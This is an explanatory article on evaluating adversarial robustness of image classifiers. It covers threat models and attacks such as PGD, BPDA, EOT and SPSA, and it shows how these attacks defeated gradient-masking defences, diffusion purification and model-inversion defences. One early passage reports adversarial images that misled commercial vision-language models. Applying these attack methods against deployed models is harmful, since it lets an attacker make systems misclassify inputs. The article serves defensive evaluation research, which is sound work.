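# Why reliable robustness evaluation matters for claimed defences in adversarial machine learning

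## What a robustness evaluation measures and what a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture as a list of numbers and return a label such as "ostrich" or "car". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and picture they tried, they found an altered version that looked almost the same to a person but that the network misclassified.

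Attacks are procedures that search for adversarial examples, and defences are changes to a model or its training meant to leave fewer of them to find. A robustness evaluation tests a defence, usually by running one or more attacks on a set of test images and reporting the share that the model still classifies correctly. That share depends on the attack as well as the model, which causes most of the problems in this field. The stakes have also risen. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images with a standard attack on public models and found that the same images misled commercial vision-language models whose weights the team had never seen.

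### The threat model

Any classifier fails if the attacker may swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

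An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Evaluations usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker can use the model's weights and the design of the defence. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as a small replaceable secret such as a key stays hidden.

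Capability usually means a distance and a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by that distance. The three most common distances between two pictures are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values; ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes); and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. A change that is small under one distance can be large under another. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test set of tiny colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.031, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 distance of about 96. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three. The ℓ∞ budget therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 allows only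 the second.

An attack has to stay within the limits stated in the defence's claim. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example that is small in ℓ∞ but larger than 1.5 in ℓ2 may be interesting, but it does not disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that these distances match real attackers poorly. They justify the practice by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one, although passing the narrow test does not guarantee robustness under the realistic one.

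### Two optimisation problems

Once the threat model is fixed, the search for an adversarial example becomes a problem in optimisation, and it comes in two forms. Let x be a test picture of n values with true label y, let f be the network, and let d be the chosen distance. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write the first form as

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

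Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer, and the last condition keeps x′ a valid picture. The second form drops the budget and asks how far away the nearest mistake lies:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to (largest wrong-class logit at x′) ≥ (right-class logit at x′) and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

A logit is a class score that the network produces before turning it into a probability. The second form is older. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version in 2013, looking for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label.

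An exact solution to either problem would settle whether x is robust. In the first problem, L can be the margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit. An adversarial example exists if the maximum of this loss over the allowed set is above zero, and none exists if the maximum is below zero. In the second problem, the minimum is a radius r(x), and x is robust for every budget smaller than r(x). Solving the second problem once therefore answers the question for all budgets, while the first has to be solved again for each ε.

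Neither problem is easy to solve for a neural network. In the first, the allowed set is simple (for ℓ∞ it is a box around x), but the objective is hard to maximise. A network's loss is not a concave function of its input. It can have a great many local peaks, and it is impossible to tell from the area around one peak whether there is a higher one elsewhere. If the loss were concave, any local peak would be the highest point overall, and climbing uphill would be enough to find it. In the second, the objective is a simple distance, but the constraint is highly nonlinear. The region where the network errs can be folded or broken into separate pieces, and a search may well reach a piece that is not the nearest. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss. They noted that this method would be exact if the loss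 were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduces a solver for such networks, reports that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, though some cases may be quick. If it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function that is easy to analyse, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰.

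Random sampling does not help much in finding the worst case either. Averaging over some hundreds or thousands of inputs is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but any sample of that kind can miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Similarly, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in one of their small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every picture.

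### Climbing the loss

Attacks that use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input often work. This gradient is a list with one entry per value in the picture, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A white-box attacker can compute it with roughly as much computation as one training step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack. Close to x, the loss at x + δ is approximately L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ, where ∇L is the gradient and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Under an ℓ∞ budget each entry of δ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The sum is largest when every entry takes its full size and the sign of the matching gradient entry, so the attack is

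x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The same reasoning explains why such tiny changes do so much damage. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4.8. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

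For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the one-step attack finds the most damaging perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the linear approximation holds only near x, so a single full-size step can land where the approximation is no longer accurate.

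The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. (The name is a slight misnomer, since the attack climbs the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget, one update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

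The step size α sets how far each value moves per step. The projection Π returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed set, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each value. For example, if a value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again, which cannot happen in the one-step attack.

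PGD's result depends on its starting point, so the attacker usually widens the search by running it from several random points inside the allowed set, a practice called random restarts. The attack on an input succeeds if any run produces a misclassified picture.

Mądry and colleagues investigated how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test pictures, on both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attack. The runs ended at peaks that lay far apart, yet the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack which uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might still exist. All 100,000 runs could have missed such a peak if its base were very narrow. The experiment is good evidence about what gradient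 climbing finds on the networks they tested, but weaker evidence about the true maximum or about defences that work differently.

### Success settles an input and failure does not

When an attack returns an altered picture, anyone can check the result. Running the model once shows whether it mislabels the picture, and measuring the distance from the original shows whether the change is within the allowed limit. If both are true, the model is not robust on that input, no matter how the attacker found the picture.

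If the attack instead finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a recent monograph on deep learning theory, distinguishes an attack, which is a search, from a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. PGD is a heuristic attack, so its failure does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. More steps and restarts may make a failure more persuasive, but they do not make it a proof.

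*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way round a defence, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. They also warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. Attacks are frequently run by the people who proposed the defence, and these people would like the attacks to fail.

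### Certified, true and measured accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify. Evaluators want this number but usually cannot compute it. Measured robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that were run. Certified robust accuracy is the share for which there is a proof of robustness. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on an input, but a failed attack does not show that it is, so true robust accuracy is at most the measured figure and at least the certified one.

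For a given test set, let P be the inputs with a proof, R the inputs that are in fact robust, and S the inputs that survive every attack in the evaluation. If the proofs are sound, every input in P also belongs to R. If the attacks respect the threat model, every input in R also belongs to S, because an attack cannot find what does not exist. Dividing the sizes of the three sets by the number of test inputs gives

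certified ≤ true ≤ measured.

A picture that the model gets wrong before any attack belongs to none of these sets, because leaving it unchanged counts as a perturbation of size zero. Both conditions can fail in practice. An attack that doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1 may "break" a picture that is robust under the stated limits, which pushes the measured figure below the true one. A bug in a verifier can push the certified figure above the true one.

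Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the same relation in terms of risk, meaning expected loss. This reverses the inequality, so any attack gives a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between the true risk and the risk measured by one attack the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. They also contrast attack-based estimates, which can only overstate robustness, with ordinary testing, where a held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate.

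A made-up evaluation of 1,000 images shows how the bounds work. The model classifies 900 of them correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 300 of those 900, and attack B breaks 350, including 200 that A failed to break. A verifier proves 320 images robust.

| Evidence | Images left | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% |
| Attack A alone | 600 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 550 | 55% |
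| A and B together, image by image | 400 | 40% |
| Proofs of robustness | 320 | 32% |

Someone who ran only attack A would report 60% robust accuracy. Someone who ran both attacks and quoted the lower figure would report 55%, which is still at least 15 points too high, because the attacks broke partly different images: 150 fell to both, 150 only to A and 200 only to B. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the right procedure is to take the worst result for each image and then average, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the widely used AutoAttack suite, combines dissimilar attacks partly because attacks with similar overall scores may succeed on different images.

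The true value lies between 32% and 40%, so the obscurity of the model to attack A is between 20 and 28 points. The 80 images in between are undecided because no attack has broken them and the verifier has not proved them robust. Either a better attack or a longer run of the verifier could narrow the range. If the attack broke 30 of the 80 and the verifier proved the other 50 robust, both bounds would meet at 37%. That figure would still describe only these 1,000 images. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs cover a specific set of examples and guarantee nothing about new ones.

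Most published evaluations give only an upper bound on robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, as the most widely used standardised benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows the same practice on 1,024 images. True robustness may be lower than the reported figure, although readers tend to take that figure as an estimate or even a guarantee.

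### What an inflated figure costs

An unreliable evaluation most clearly harms the people who rely on the defence. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The original style of evaluation gave it 75% accuracy under attack, but their stronger attack reduced that to below 10%. An operator who trusted the first figure would expect an attacker to get about one picture in four misclassified, when the attacker could get more than nine in ten misclassified.

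Overestimating robustness can also make a weaker defence rank above a stronger one. In the same comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on PGD examples, initially scored 47%, far behind PixelDefend, and the stronger attack lowered its score only slightly. Athalye and colleagues independently measured 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for the adversarially trained network, using different attacks. Anyone choosing by the original figures would have picked the much weaker defence. *RobustBench* (2020) gives this as a reason to standardise evaluation, because error-prone tests that overestimate robustness make it hard to tell which ideas are promising.

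Standardised evaluations can still overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built combinations of attacks automatically and ran them, without tuning, on 45 of the top defences on the RobustBench leaderboard. For 29 of them, they found a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the best previously known. The earlier figures were valid upper bounds, but looser than necessary.

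Evaluating against a weak attack can also affect which designs researchers pursue. Accuracy measured under an attack is true adversarial accuracy plus obscurity, the share of inputs for which adversarial examples exist but the attack misses them. A researcher who keeps whichever design scores best will favour a gain in either. Hiding adversarial examples from one attack may well be easier than removing them, so repeated selection against a weak attack can favour models that are only hard to attack in that one way. Uesato and colleagues warn of this when they write that models may be optimised for the surrogate risk, which is measured with a specific attack, instead of the true risk. Training with the same weak attack has a similar weakness, since the model never learns from the adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

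## Defences that make the gradient useless to an attack

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If the gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, the attack fails even though they still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and few people cause it intentionally. In most of the cases below, the proposers had some other reason to expect robustness, ran a standard attack, and took its failure as confirmation.

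### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed the best-known early case, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It works through the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities that add up to one. With a setting T called the temperature, the probability of class i is

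F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T).

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it pushes the largest towards 1. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, runs it on the training pictures and keeps its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. A second network of the same design then learns from the soft labels at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 before using this second network.

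Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to keep the network from fitting its training pictures too tightly. They also worked out how strongly each output depends on each pixel x_j:

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j).

For the same logits, raising the softmax temperature T makes the network's output less sensitive to its input. Papernot et al. argued that the trained weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said that this step needed more formal analysis.

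Their measurements seemed to support their claims. They used a targeted attack that changes up to 112 pixel values by a large amount, and tried to make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of 100 test pictures. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. It also shrank the gradients, whose average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 pictures for the undistilled network. The next year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the one-step gradient sign attack.

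The weak point was the assumption about the logits. A network trained at T = 100 still has to produce confident answers, so it learns logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an MNIST image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100. If the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 5 in an ordinary network, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%. With logits 100 times larger, the gap is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. In the formula above, every term that compares two different classes contains both of their probabilities, and at least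 one of these is now zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the network still gives every picture the same label and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the gradient becomes too small for a gradient attack to use. Distillation also retrains the network, so its effect is not exactly the same, but the comparison shows why a tiny gradient is poor evidence of robustness.

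Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the logits by T again inside the attack. With this and two small changes to the rule for choosing pixels, the attack reached its target label on 96.4% of MNIST pictures and changed 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of pictures against an ordinary network, although they note this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

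A month later they published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left the softmax out of the objective and worked on the logits directly. For a target label t, the ℓ2 version of the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x+δ) − z_t(x+δ), 0 ) over δ,

where δ is the change to the picture and c is a constant that the attacker finds by search. The second term falls to zero once the target has the largest logit, and its gradient does not vanish before then. This attack and its versions for two other distances succeeded on 100% of pictures from distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

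The attack had no size limit, so its 100% success rate is less informative than the size of the changes it made. Distillation did make those changes somewhat larger. With target labels chosen at random, the average ℓ2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This is a far smaller benefit than the two-hundredfold drop in attack success that distillation's proposers had measured on MNIST. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and offered a variant.

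Dividing the logits by T did not make the one-step gradient sign attack work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and several defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. They distinguish three kinds: shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong; stochastic gradients, which vary from run to run; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which shrink towards zero or grow out of control in a long computation.

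Quantisation is a simple way to shatter a gradient. Suppose a defence g rounds a pixel value x to the nearest of the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 before classification. Let the margin loss be g(x) − 0.6, so the classifier is wrong whenever the rounded value is above 0.6. The pixel starts at 0.60, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.05. It rounds to 0.5, which gives a margin loss of −0.1 and a correct answer. By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the margin loss with respect to g(x), which is 1, times the slope of g, which is 0 because rounding is flat around 0.60. PGD therefore leaves the pixel at 0.60. But there is an adversarial example only 0.03 away, because a pixel at 0.63 rounds to 0.75, which gives a margin loss of +0.15 and a wrong answer.

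Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth stand-in for it when computing the gradient. If g leaves a picture roughly unchanged, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. The gradient is then approximately

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), taken at u = g(x).

In the example, the estimated gradient becomes 1. With steps of 0.01, the attack moves the pixel to 0.61 and 0.62 without changing the margin loss, and then to 0.63, where the classifier fails. The attack should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. When the team used it on the forward pass as well, the attack on one defence stopped working and the attack on another became many times less effective.

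Thermometer encoding, a defence of this kind, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold. Its proposers designed an attack for these discrete inputs, trained their network on that attack, and measured 80% accuracy under it on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass and brought the accuracy down to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without any encoding. They attribute this to the network having learned to resist only the weaker attack used in its training.

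A gradient can also exist and still point the wrong way. One of the nine methods detects adversarial examples from their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score based on the distances between a picture's activations inside the network and those of its nearest neighbours. The score is differentiable, but its gradient refers to the current neighbours, which change as the picture moves. The proposers tried an attack that lowered the score while fooling the classifier, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues simply ignored the detector. They made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as ordinary pictures. (The proposers say that they did not intend the method as a defence.)

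Randomised defences need a different approach, because the gradient from one run describes only that run. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k runs with random choices t₁, …, t_k:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and a single run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time.

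Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's neurons at random. Its proposers had tested it only against a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its proposers had tested it against a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, dismissing a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

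Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop before classifying. PixelDefend adjusts each picture to make it more probable under a generative model of natural pictures. Defense-GAN uses many gradient steps to look for the closest picture that an image generator can produce. Differentiating through such a loop multiplies many factors together. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.8 per step shrinks the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and a factor of 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger.

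A change of variables can take the loop out of the calculation. Let g be the loop, and find a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pictures. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the gradient no longer passes through the loop. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator G, and the attack is

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z,

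where ℓ is a term that falls as the classifier moves towards a mistake. This always found an adversarial example, with changes averaging about 1.4 times the size needed against an unprotected network.

However, these examples defeat only an ideal Defense-GAN that finds the closest picture exactly. The real one searches imperfectly, so it alters even pictures that came from its own generator. These changes were often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA to attack the real system and succeeded 45% of the time. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore seems to come from errors in its search.

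The table compares all nine methods. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no earlier accuracy.

| Method | Effect on the gradient | Test set and budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50%; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training |
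| Input transformations (such as JPEG compression) | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | — (proposers' own attack: 0% success) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | — | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
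| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | — (proposers' attack: under 5% success on the strongest version) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Not masked | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | — (claim upheld) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not masked | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Both methods that held up are forms of adversarial training. The cascade version adds adversarial examples made on one network to the training set of another. Athalye and colleagues attribute its modest claim to its proposers having run a strong iterative attack on it. The sample is small and comes from a single conference, but every paper in it had passed peer review, and most proposers had tried to attack their own defence.

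### Searching without a gradient

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year by avoiding the gradient where it was of no use. They used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, an older method that needs only the output of the function. It picks a random direction v whose entries are all +1 or −1, takes a small step δ each way, and compares the results. For an objective J, the estimated gradient is

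ĝ = v · [J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / (2δ).

The attacker averages this estimate over many directions, then steps and projects as in PGD. Because δ is finite, SPSA can detect changes beyond a flat spot. For the quantised pixel at 0.60, a step of δ = 0.05 compares 0.65, which rounds to 0.75, with 0.55, which rounds to 0.5. The estimated slope is 2.5, so the pixel moves up. With δ = 0.01, both values round to 0.5 and the estimate is zero again, so the method depends on choosing δ well.

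Estimating the gradient from random directions also takes a lot of computation. Each direction changes every pixel at once, so the estimate for one pixel contains noise from all the others. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image are about equal in size, the noise in a one-direction estimate is about 55 times larger than the signal, and it takes about 3,000 directions to make the two equal. Attacks can use far fewer directions per step because errors partly cancel over many steps, but Uesato and colleagues still describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

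The SPSA attack reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defence on ImageNet to 0%, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. A transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for one model and tries them on another, had left accuracy at 15%. SPSA also cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10%. It was used there because vanishing gradients made a direct gradient attack impractical.

Uesato and colleagues also broke two defences with gradient-based attacks. The first, the high-level guided denoiser, is a network that cleans pictures before classification. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. Its proposers' white-box test attacked the wrong model, because it used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser. In a replication, the defended model kept 75% accuracy. But the denoiser is an ordinary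 differentiable network and does not mask the gradient. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. For the second defence, random resizing and padding, they averaged gradients, much as in EOT, and cut accuracy from 36% to 1%.

They also used SPSA to look for hidden gradient masking in an adversarially trained network. The network still classified 51% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of pictures fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. They call this far from conclusive because both attacks are heuristic, but an attack that ignores the gradient would probably have done better if the gradient had been misleading.

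### Diffusion purification

The same problems returned a few years later with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. A diffusion-based defence adds noise to the incoming picture for some number of steps, in the hope of drowning the attacker's changes, then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. One noising step is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · n_t,

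where β_t sets the amount of noise and n_t is a fresh random draw. Each denoising step runs a large neural network and may add further randomness. An attacker therefore faces a random defence and a very long computation at once, and storing all the intermediate results for an exact gradient often takes more memory than is available.

Evaluators had dealt with this in two ways. Some used BPDA, which does not need the defence's own gradient. The paper that proposed DiffPure, a prominent defence of this type, used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards to recover the gradient. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

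In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared both approaches with direct differentiation through the defence. When memory ran out, they differentiated through a surrogate that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Their main attack was PGD with 200 updates, each using a gradient averaged over 20 random runs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DISCO and SODEF are purification methods that do not use diffusion.

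| Defence | Earlier way of getting a gradient | Accuracy under that attack | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |
| SODEF | Adjoint method | 57.8% | 49.3% |

SODEF's classifier scores 53.7% with no purification. So an evaluator using the adjoint method would have concluded that SODEF helped, while direct gradients suggest that it made the classifier slightly worse.

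BPDA had broken several of the 2018 defences, but here it produced some of the highest accuracy figures for the defences under attack. DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under it. BPDA depends on how well its stand-in approximates the defence, and the identity function is probably a poor approximation of a process that adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. AutoAttack, the standard suite, was also less effective than PGD with averaging, and left DiffPure at 63.6%. Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient is only an approximation, but it was more useful to the attacker than an adjoint gradient that is exact in theory.

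Later work has mostly tried to make the full gradient practical to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes it in segments to save memory, and adds a loss at intermediate steps to disrupt the denoising. *ADBM* (2024) uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. It also uses many PGD steps, with many random runs per step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that earlier evaluations had overestimated the benefit of diffusion models, and still identifies internal randomness and the resources needed to compute the full gradient as the main obstacles to testing them. Even the 46.8% figure for DiffPure is only an upper bound on its robustness.

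### Model inversion

A recent case comes from privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone with white-box access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct recognisable pictures of the people in its training data. The usual method is to search for an input to an image generator that produces a face the classifier identifies as the chosen person. As with adversarial examples, the search can fail even when such an input exists.

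Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that the field has repeated the mistakes of adversarial-example research by testing new defences with one fixed attack. They kept the trained models and the generator and changed two things in the attack: they raised the learning rate, which sets the step size, tenfold, and they replaced the loss. Both of their replacements are versions of cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. With p_c as the probability of the chosen person and C as the number of people, the gradient of the loss with respect to that person's logit is

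p_c − (1 − α + α/C).

With α = 0, which is ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient goes to zero as p_c approaches one, much as it did in distilled networks. The other version uses α = −0.05, which keeps the gradient near −0.05 even when the classifier is almost certain, so the search continues to improve the face.

Leakage here is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the intended person. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, the best of the old and new attacks raised leakage from 10.5% to 69.2% for the NegLS defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% for the Trap-MID defence. Across two datasets and 13 ways of training the main network, leakage rose in 25 of 26 cases.

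Masking explains only part of the increase in NegLS's leakage. The new attacks are also better in general, since leakage from an undefended model rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS still leaks less than the undefended model under these attacks, but the gap has shrunk from about 72 points to 28. On CelebA, another face dataset, NegLS's leakage barely changed, from 34.0% to 35.9%. The score also depends on the classifier used to recognise the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the same reconstructions scored 43.0% with the standard classifier and 90.1% with an adversarially trained one. Evaluations with adversarial examples avoid this problem because they measure success by the attacked model's own output.

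### What a better optimiser would have fixed

Many of these attacks got stuck, and a solver with stronger convergence guarantees would not necessarily have prevented it. PGD has no reliable test for whether it has reached a good solution. Some solvers can report that they have reached a stationary point, where no small allowed step improves the objective to first order, but that guarantee applies only to the objective and gradient that the attacker supplies. At 0.60, the quantised pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, so such a solver could stop there at once and correctly report success, even though there is an adversarial example 0.03 away.

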